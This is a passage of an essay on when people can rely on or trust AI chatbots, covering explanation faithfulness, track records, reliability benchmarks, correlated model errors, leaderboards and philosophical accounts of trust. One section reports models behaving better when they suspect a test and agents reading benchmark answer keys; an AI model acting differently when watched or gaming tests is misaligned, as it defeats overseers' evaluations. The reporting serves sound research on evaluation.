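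Other evidence suggests that models can report something about how they choose. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between products such as refrigerators, using randomly assigned weights for five attributes. The models' reports of how much each attribute counted correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while untrained models' reports showed almost no correlation. However, the training may have taught the models facts about their preferences without enabling them to observe a decision as they made it.

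It is hard to tell how faithful the newest models are. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's more powerful models have been improving on the company's own measure, but OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its chain of thought is less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's.

### People misreport their reasons too

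*Stranger than Fiction* describes a supposed consumer survey in which psychologists asked people to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Participants strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but didn't mention its position when they gave their reasons. The position worked much like a hint planted in a test of a chatbot. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded from evidence like this that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes.

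*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* notes that different parts of psychology have given very different answers about how well people know the reasons for their choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people may correctly report what they considered without knowing how it affected their choice. For instance, a shopper might remember comparing the stitching but not realise that it hadn't affected their choice.

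So the tenant should also be a little suspicious of a neighbour's account of their own reasoning. But the tenant can ask where the 30 days came from, which is easier for the neighbour to report. The neighbour can probably remember whether it was a leaflet or someone in a bar, and that is most of what the tenant needs to know. A model that answers from its training has no memory of the pages it learned the deadline from. If the tenant asks for its source, it generates a plausible one, just as it generated the deadline. If the chatbot searched the web first, the software may list the pages it opened. That list doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, although it doesn't prove that the answer came from those pages.

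We can also use a person's explanation to predict what else they can do. A child who explains how to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 can probably add 47 and 85 too, because the child uses that method. Claude's explanation doesn't support the same inference, because Claude used a different method from the one it described. Claude may well get the next sum right, but we have to judge that by how often it gets sums right.

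### What explanations do to readers

Most people judge an explanation by how convincing they find it, without checking it line by line or investigating where it came from. Steyvers and colleagues found that greater length alone can make an explanation more convincing.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations help a reader judge a forecast. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model explained in prose how much each input had contributed to the prediction. Two other language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. The explanations did not significantly improve these readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the readers estimated how far off the forecast was, and some saw an explanation written for a different week.

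| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this week's forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is rather weak, because the differences are small and the effect of an explanation from the wrong week narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

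The result was clearer in the last task, where the researchers fed the program false figures for past electricity use, which made its forecasts unreliable. The readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations correctly described how the program had used the false figures. Even a faithful explanation can therefore make a bad forecast look sensible, at least to another language model.

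In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59% of the time.

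Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations to see which ones predicted right answers and which predicted the answers teams chose. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were strong signs that an answer was right, but the teams were drawn to quotations and similar wording. Whether an explanation tied its answer to specific evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both. Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues in the question. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so easier questions may have produced both better explanations and better decisions. Explanations were also seldom the main reason teams revised an answer. An observer attributed 55% of these decisions to agreement between AIs and only 4% to an explanation.

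In another part of the game, the AI agents could answer on the team's behalf before anyone had seen their answers. Teams could only control an agent by muting it for the rest of the game. With no reasons to examine, they based this decision mainly on how accurate the agent had been recently. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, but 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have.

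### Reasons that anyone can check

Some arguments are so easy to check that it doesn't matter who made them. Suppose someone tells you that 8,051 isn't a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. Finding the factors takes some work, but you can confirm the multiplication in a minute. You'll get the same result whether the claim came from a mathematician, a habitual liar or a language model that guessed.

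Computer-checked proofs make this possible for arguments that are too long to check by hand. The prover writes the proof in a formal language, where every step must apply a fixed rule to axioms, definitions or earlier results. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. In Lean, a widely used system, a small core program does the final checking. A mathematician who trusts that core can accept a proof thousands of lines long without understanding how anyone found it.

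Goldman's fraction shows why the prover's character becomes irrelevant. Let H be a mathematical statement and let A mean that the checker accepts a proof of it. Acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of H by

$$\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \text{not } H)}$$

If the checker and its axioms are sound, the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so the bottom of the fraction is zero and H must be true. This holds for every prover, even a dishonest one, because the checker rejects all bad proofs and submitting them only wastes computing time. With an ordinary argument, the bottom of the fraction depends on the speaker, since a skilled debater can make many false claims sound convincing. The proof also doesn't have to show how the model found it. The theorem would still be true if the model found the proof by trial and error and then gave a false account of its method.

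Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. A reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense could draw a false conclusion from a correct proof. A malicious prover could exploit a misunderstanding like this or a bug in the checker, so the prover's character matters unless the statement is clear and the checker is sound.

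Tests provide weaker support for computer code, because they cover only the cases that someone tries. A program that gives wrong results for 5% of inputs will pass 20 randomly chosen tests 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and 100 such tests about 0.6% of the time. But a model that writes both the program and its tests might test only the cases that work, and then passing the tests would be little better evidence than the model's claim that the program works.

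The chatbot can quote the statute and give the section number, though it can't formally prove a legal deadline, which depends on the wording of a law and the facts of the tenancy. If the quotation cuts the time needed for an equally good check from 15 minutes to 3, the check costs the tenant 1 dollar instead of 5, and is worth doing unless the answer is more than 99.8% likely to be right. The tenant catches an error if the quoted sentence isn't in the statute, and otherwise knows that the law contains those words, however the chatbot came up with them. The tenant should also read the next few paragraphs and check the date of the text, because a genuine quotation can leave out an exception or come from a version no longer in force.

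## Can a model earn a track record and a reputation?

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a layperson can have about an expert. The tenant already has a small one for the chatbot, which has given twenty good answers about recipes and train times. How much that record supports trusting the chatbot on a legal deadline depends on how many answers it covers, what they were about and whether the same system is still answering.

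### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails at some kind of task with probability p, and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a clean run of 300 tasks has a probability of about 4.9%. To find the failure rate at which a clean run becomes this unlikely, set the probability to 5%:

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

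If a model completes n tasks with no failures, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Even if all twenty good answers were about tenancy law, they would therefore support only a failure rate below about 14%. To reach the tenant's threshold of 99%, the chatbot would need to give roughly 300 answers about deadlines, all correct. One mistake in 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

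A track record alone can't practically show that a system has a very low failure rate. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with a clean record would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so engineers also have to study how the system could fail.

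The rule assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, that the same system does them, that it works the same way when nobody is testing it, and that its failures are independent. All four assumptions can fail for language models.

### Do successes carry over to other tasks?

People rarely test a model on the exact task they need done, so they have to generalise from how it does on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left it unchanged.

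The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted more revisions after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%). It also predicted that a correct answer about a TV sitcom would not strengthen people's belief that a model can do arithmetic, but that a mistake in chemistry would change how well they expect the model to answer questions about metabolism.

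A model's abilities may not go together as a person's do, so these sensible ways to judge a person may not work for a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may use it for all their mathematics. If their questions are split equally among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong, whereas a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

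Llama 2 70B correctly tracked which positions some football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a second problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also measured how well eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who requires 99%, as the tenant does. The reversal is fragile, because all eight scores at 99% were between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of people's judgments.

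Other experiments also suggest that people judge an AI's abilities as they would a person's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, so a mistake on a task humans find easy lowers their opinion of the AI more than a mistake on a hard one.

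Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected people to rely less on an AI tool after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones, but didn't find this. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which is not a significant difference.

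The number of failures affected people's bids, though less than it should have. They bid 27 cents on average after one failure and 21 cents after five. For someone who doesn't mind risk, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 45 cents here, and one that works half the time is worth 25. Participants may have bid less than these values partly because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted their own ability.

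### Why an exam shows less about a model than about a person

An exam covers a small part of a subject, but we infer from a pass that someone knows the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few, and they do so consistently. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

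Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions about a concept a keystone if, of all the interpretations people actually hold, only the correct one leads to correct answers on every question. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model may interpret the concept in a way that no person does. It can then answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere, which the researchers call potemkin understanding.

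GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme. It would be strange for a person to do all three.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had a definition right, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example to order and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misjudged just over a quarter of the examples that they had to classify. (The paper gives this last figure as 55%, because it uses a scale on which guessing scores 100%.)

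No group of people did the same tasks, so the study can't show how many people with a correct definition would also have failed. Mancoridis and colleagues give only examples to support their claim that the failures look unlike human ones. Newer models may also do much better than these seven, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but higher exam scores wouldn't show this, because the question is whether exam scores carry over to use.

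A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on others from the same pool. We can expect a model that passes this year's bar exam to pass next year's. A law graduate who passes can probably also notice when a tenant seeking advice hasn't said when they moved out, and ask, but a model's pass is weaker evidence that it can do this.

### Is it still the same system?

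A lawyer changes slowly, so last year's cases are decent evidence about this year's. A chatbot's record can become outdated faster, because its developer can replace the model behind it without changing the chatbot's name. When Anthropic updated Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, for instance, the model began to guess more often when it lacked the answer. Developers can also change things users don't see, such as the model's hidden instructions, how long it reasons and which tools it can use.

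A model's results can vary even when nobody changes anything. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever a model allowed it, ran every task five times, and still got different outcomes. One cause is that the load on a server can change how it groups its calculations, and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

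The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a test for general assistants, from which they took 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other was τ-bench, which simulated an airline's customer service. They used twelve measures, divided into four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs |
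| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every task has a consistency of 0.36 in the long run. An agent that always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest has a consistency of 1. Both agents are 80% accurate, but a user can learn from the second agent's record which tasks to give it. The first agent has a 33% chance of doing any given task correctly five times in a row.

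### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The same team runs Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The table shows three of the 15 agents on the tracker's leaderboard.

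| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The least accurate agent is nearly as consistent as the other two because it fails consistently. The most accurate agent's AUROC is barely above chance, so its confidence hardly distinguishes the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. The most reliable agent lost no accuracy when the researchers made its tools fail, but lost 16% of its accuracy when they reworded the instructions.

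However, the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scale. Most agents, including the least accurate one, already score perfectly or almost perfectly at coping with faulty tools, so that part of the reliability average has almost no room to rise. Between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one, the failure rate falls by about 70%, from 83% to 25%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than in the raw scores.

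Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons in *New Paper* why they could be wrong. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They also accept that unpredictable failures wouldn't matter if they were rare enough, and estimate that unsupervised high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

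By the rule of three, demonstrating the upper figure would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure. This study uses 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. A perfect score on 26 tasks supports a failure rate below about 11%. Running each task five times shows how consistent the agent is, but the 130 runs still cover only 26 different tasks.

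### When a model suspects a test

A model's good record on tests may not show how it behaves elsewhere, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the company's tests of that model, describes cases in which the model said that someone seemed to be testing it. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the suspicion.

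Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests but recognises 270 of them as tests. Only the other 30 are evidence of what it does when it doesn't suspect a test, and 30 passes support a failure rate below about 10%, not the 1% that 300 would support. In practice, nobody knows exactly which 30 those are, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Agents can also learn by accident that they are being tested. When Princeton's researchers audited their own setup for GAIA, they found that agents could identify the benchmark from the names of some folders. The agents also had access to files containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went directly to a website with a copy of the answer key. The researchers have since fixed these problems. Looking up answers is different from behaving well for an inspector, but it makes a track record just as unreliable.

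### Copies make the same mistakes

Ten copies of a chatbot that agree on a deadline are worth far less than ten independent lawyers who do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation ρ of 0.68. With N agents, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

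which is about 1.4 for ten agents. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy on its own (70.2%).

The same formula applies to track records. If a chatbot answers 300 questions that all depend on one statute, its successes are strongly correlated, and the 300 answers may be little more evidence of its reliability than one. Its mistakes are correlated too. A model that has learned the wrong deadline may give it to everyone who asks, while a lawyer who misremembers a deadline misleads a few clients.

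Asking models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

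In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't identify which one.

Suppose the tenant asks two chatbots, each right 80% of the time, and they agree. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong dates, a date they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that both are right on 75% of questions and both are wrong on 15%, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong date 87% of the time. They then agree on about 88% of questions, and a date they agree on is right only about 85% of the time (75/88). That is five points better than asking one chatbot, but still below the 99%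 the tenant needs.

Even the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The true excess could be smaller, because 17 is a small count and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model "wrong" at once.

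### Rankings as reputation

Most people don't have time to build a track record for a model themselves, so they rely on its reputation, much of which comes from public rankings. A ranking combines far more tests than any one user could run, but it can be wrong in ways that are hard for outsiders to see.

Scoring mistakes can be large. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter of an answer, so it misjudged models that wrote at length. This shifted the measured accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26 percentage points. Some rankings use a language model as the judge instead. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. It also marks down better models for right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

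In other rankings, such as Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous replies and vote for the one they prefer. These votes measure what users like, which is not necessarily what is true. Companies can also choose what to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

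The fear of losing a good reputation can keep a small-town lawyer careful, but a model has nothing to lose. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs a tenant 500 dollars. The developer may lose a customer, but only if the tenant discovers the mistake and blames the chatbot. If one tenant in five does so and cancels a subscription worth 240 dollars a year, the mistake costs the developer 48 dollars on average, leaving aside any legal liability.

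Vullioud, Clément and colleagues proposed that people take a confident speaker seriously because the speaker stands to lose more by being wrong. But when a chatbot says "definitely" instead of "probably", its developer risks hardly any more. Large customers have more influence over developers than individual users do. A law firm that pays for thousands of accounts can run its own tests and change suppliers if the results are bad, so developers have good reason to care about the kinds of error such firms look for.

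*Trust via Reputation of Conviction* (Iyengar, 2026) proposes giving AI agents reputations. An agent would gain reputation when independent sources came to agree with a position it had taken, and lose it when they didn't. These checks would continue for as long as people used the agent. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. It also depends on the sources being independent, and if they are language models, they may confirm an agent's mistake because they share it.

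### Forecasting, where models have a public record

Forecasting contests avoid many of these problems. Entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so there is no answer key to leak. Recognising the contest doesn't help a model, because it can't look up the outcome. Anyone can later check the forecasts against what happened, and the scoring penalises unjustified confidence.

Models have done very well under these conditions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled, so comparisons between teams are more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters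 with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

Someone who wants a forecast on a similar question now has as good a reason to consult one of those bots as to consult a professional. But the record belongs to the whole system, including its instructions and how it searches for news, not to every chatbot that uses the same model. If the operator swaps in a new model, the old scores become weaker evidence. A bot that predicts elections well may also be wrong about other subjects, such as the deadline for suing a landlord.

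Consulting several models may add little to consulting one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how similar the models' judgments are, because an error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently gave an event a 20% chance would both be off by 80 percentage points if it happened. Some of the events may also have been in the models' training data. That is a risk with any test on past events, and a reason to prefer tests on events that haven't happened yet.

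### Testing a model on demand

A model's record can also be better than any person's. A lawyer's record consists of whatever cases came in, and it may take years to find out how the lawyer handles an unusual one. A researcher can test a model on such a case today, for example a tenant who moved out on 29 February, without harming a client if the model gets it wrong. The researcher can also change one fact at a time, or ask the same question in twenty wordings, without the model remembering the earlier attempts.

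Testing a model is also cheap. The experiments Chen reports, on up to 67 models, cost about $270 in total. A lawyer would need 75 hours to answer 300 questions about deadlines at 15 minutes each, and few would agree to do it.

A tenants' advice charity could therefore build the record our tenant lacks. It could draw 300 questions at random from those people send in, establish the right answers, and put the questions to one fixed version of a chatbot with the settings tenants will use. If the chatbot answered all 300 correctly, the charity could say with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than about 1% of such questions wrong. The tenant needs to know this error rate before skipping the check.

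Because the questions would be a random sample of real ones, it wouldn't matter if many were about the same few rules, as long as tenants kept asking about those rules equally often. Relying on the model for a question about an obscure local rule would still be risky, since the sample might contain only one or two like it. The charity would also have to repeat the test after each model update, correct its answer key whenever the law changed, and keep the questions private so that later models couldn't learn them in training.

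## Can a model be trusted, or only relied on?

If the charity ran its test and the chatbot answered all 300 questions correctly, the tenant would have good grounds for relying on the deadlines it gives, but trusting it might be different. A neighbour who promised to look up the date and didn't bother would owe the tenant an apology, but it isn't clear that a chatbot can owe anyone anything. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine, largely because they disagree about what trust is.

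### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when they are let down. A person who trusted someone may feel betrayed, while a person who only relied on them can only be disappointed. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, gives the example of someone who walks past your door every day at five to noon, so you start to use this as a signal to leave for class. If they stay at home one day, you may be late, but you have no complaint against them unless they had promised to knock. Baier thought that we feel betrayed because we had counted on the other person's goodwill. On her account, people can rely on objects but can't trust them.

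Some trust seems to need no goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Katherine Hawley (2014) therefore replaced goodwill with commitment. In her view, trusting someone to do something means taking them to have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) retell her example of John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably predict that he'll bring some tomorrow, but if he doesn't, he hasn't betrayed them, because he never committed to feeding them.

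A chatbot can write "I'll remind you before the deadline" to a tenant even if the software has no way to send reminders. No reminder will arrive, though nobody will have decided to break what looked like a promise. If the developer had advertised reminders, the tenant could complain to the company, but the tenant's trust would then be in the company rather than in the chatbot.

Nguyen thinks there is also a form of trust that suits objects. Climbers trust their ropes, and people trust their online calendars when deciding where to go. Trusting something in this sense means being generally disposed not to question whether it will work. This differs from reliance, because people can rely on something while questioning it at every step. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that says not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. A runner may have to rely on one to get across, but should slow down and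 look for something to hold.

Nguyen argues that when something we had stopped questioning fails, the shock resembles being let down by our own memory or hands, because we had made it part of how we think and act. Trust in an object isn't always trust in its manufacturer, even if anger at a faulty phone could be explained as anger at the company that made it. A climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is asking how worn it is, not what its manufacturer intended.

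*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) also connects trust with not checking, but treats trust as a matter of degree. Ferrario argues that whenever people rely on something, they trust it to some degree, and that they trust it more as they monitor it less or expect to gain more from it. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist whose AI system classifies X-rays. Bob is as good as his colleagues at accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. But he also studies the documentation, compares it with the latest research and interrupts other doctors to ask for second opinions. His reliance is as appropriate as his colleagues', but he trusts the system less because he checks it more.

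An experimenter can measure how much people check more easily than whether they expect goodwill. But people also check less for reasons unrelated to trust. If the court's website is down, the tenant has to use the chatbot's date without checking it and may worry about it all week. Ferrario partly allows for this by counting people's confidence in the system as well as how much they monitor it.

People talk as if they trust AI. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". In another study they cite, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgments about as much after hearing from either. Neither result shows whether trust in AI is a mistake. A tenant who copies the chatbot's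 date into a calendar without questioning it already trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense, whether or not that trust is deserved.

### Does a model believe what it says?

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI, including chatbots, deserves neither the trust we give people nor the trust we give objects, though he accepts that it is usually right.

Pritchard's argument about trust in people starts from the condition that a trustworthy informant presents information they believe to be true. Liars fail this condition, and so does a science teacher in an example by Jennifer Lackey. The teacher is a creationist who explains evolution very well because her job requires it, but believes none of it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks a pupil who had given up creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning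 what she believes. He considers the condition minimal because an informant can meet it and still be untrustworthy. For example, a car salesman may say nothing false and yet leave a customer's obvious misunderstanding uncorrected.

Pritchard argues that generative AI can't meet the condition because nothing can believe a claim it doesn't understand. He holds that a model has learned from a vast number of examples to mimic human thought, which isn't the same as thinking. It therefore can't believe or disbelieve what it presents, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. People who feel otherwise have fallen for the ELIZA effect (named after an early chatbot), the tendency to read understanding into humanlike output.

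The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a model lacks understanding because it mimics human text. Training on that text determines which outputs a model is rewarded for, but not how it produces them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds numbers by a method of its own. The forecasting bots that matched professionals were predicting events that nobody had yet written about, so they can't have copied the answers. Pritchard describes a general consensus that generative AI lacks understanding, though he acknowledges some dissent. But of the three works he cites in support, one dates from 2019 and another is a newspaper essay from early 2023.

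He also points out that changing an image in ways no human can see may make a system describe it completely wrongly. This is good evidence that the system doesn't see as we do, but weaker evidence that it understands nothing, because it might still understand some things in a different way from people.

Some evidence also supports his view. GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme and then couldn't use it, and small Qwen models reported at least 90% confidence in answers they then declined to bet on. If a belief is a state that guides what someone says and does across many situations, these models' beliefs were patchy at best. Philosophers who think belief requires consciousness won't accept good performance alone as enough evidence of belief. Still, the evidence doesn't support the claim that models believe nothing. A model might have something like a belief that Paris is the capital of France, but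 nothing like a belief about the filing deadline in a small town.

If models have such states, they could also fail Pritchard's condition in the way people do. Llama 3 8B, for example, stated high confidence in wrong answers that a probe of its internal activity could often detect. The model may not have been able to use that information when it stated its confidence, but it still came closer than a thermometer can to asserting something despite internal signs that it was doubtful. Better evidence that models understand would therefore make them candidates for the trust we give people, but it wouldn't show that they deserve it.

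### Usually right and safely right

Pritchard's other argument, which applies to objects as well as people, is that reliance is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, while someone dangling from its balcony isn't, even if neither falls.

A high probability of success doesn't guarantee safety in this sense. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He thinks nobody should trust it. Similarly, a lottery ticket holder who has only considered the odds can be almost certain that the ticket has lost, but doesn't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper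 takes care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe because it is indifferent to the truth. Human experts make mistakes while trying to be accurate, and liars know that they are being inaccurate. A model that hallucinates is neither trying to be accurate nor aware that it is inaccurate. It is accurate by default because it imitates expert answers, but it can easily produce a falsehood instead. Since knowledge requires safety as well as accuracy, he concludes that nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI.

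The parachute is a poor test of this idea, because a parachute that kills one jumper in a hundred is terrible whether or not it is fragile. Suppose one type of parachute contains a random device that makes it fail once in a billion jumps. Another type is very sturdy, except that one in a thousand leaves the factory with a hidden defect and won't open. Most parachutes of the second type are safe in Pritchard's sense, and none of the first are, but any sensible person would jump with the first. Pritchard says jumpers carry a reserve parachute for safety and not because the main one is unreliable. But a reserve also improves the odds. If each fails independently 1% of the time, both fail only once in 10,000 jumps.

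If a newspaper misprints one football score in 100,000, most people would still say that its readers know the scores. Someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost, when its chance of winning was one in ten million, is far less likely to be wrong, but doesn't know that it has lost. Knowledge therefore seems to depend on something besides probability.

This is why perfect calibration wouldn't give knowledge on Pritchard's view. The ticket holder can have exactly as much confidence as the odds justify and still not know. If a chatbot states 99% confidence and such answers are right 99% of the time, the tenant has an accurate estimate of the risk, but nothing that rules out this answer being one of the 1% that are wrong. Safety depends on how easily this particular answer could have been wrong, which a success rate doesn't settle.

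The tenant may still be right to rely on the answer. One of Pritchard's own examples of trusting an object is a golfer who trusts a weather app. Forecasts can easily be wrong, but if it stays dry nine times in ten when the app gives a 90% chance of dry weather, the golfer knows enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. The rule for when to skip a check also depends only on the probability and the costs. Knowledge might matter more if the tenant had to tell a judge what the deadline was.

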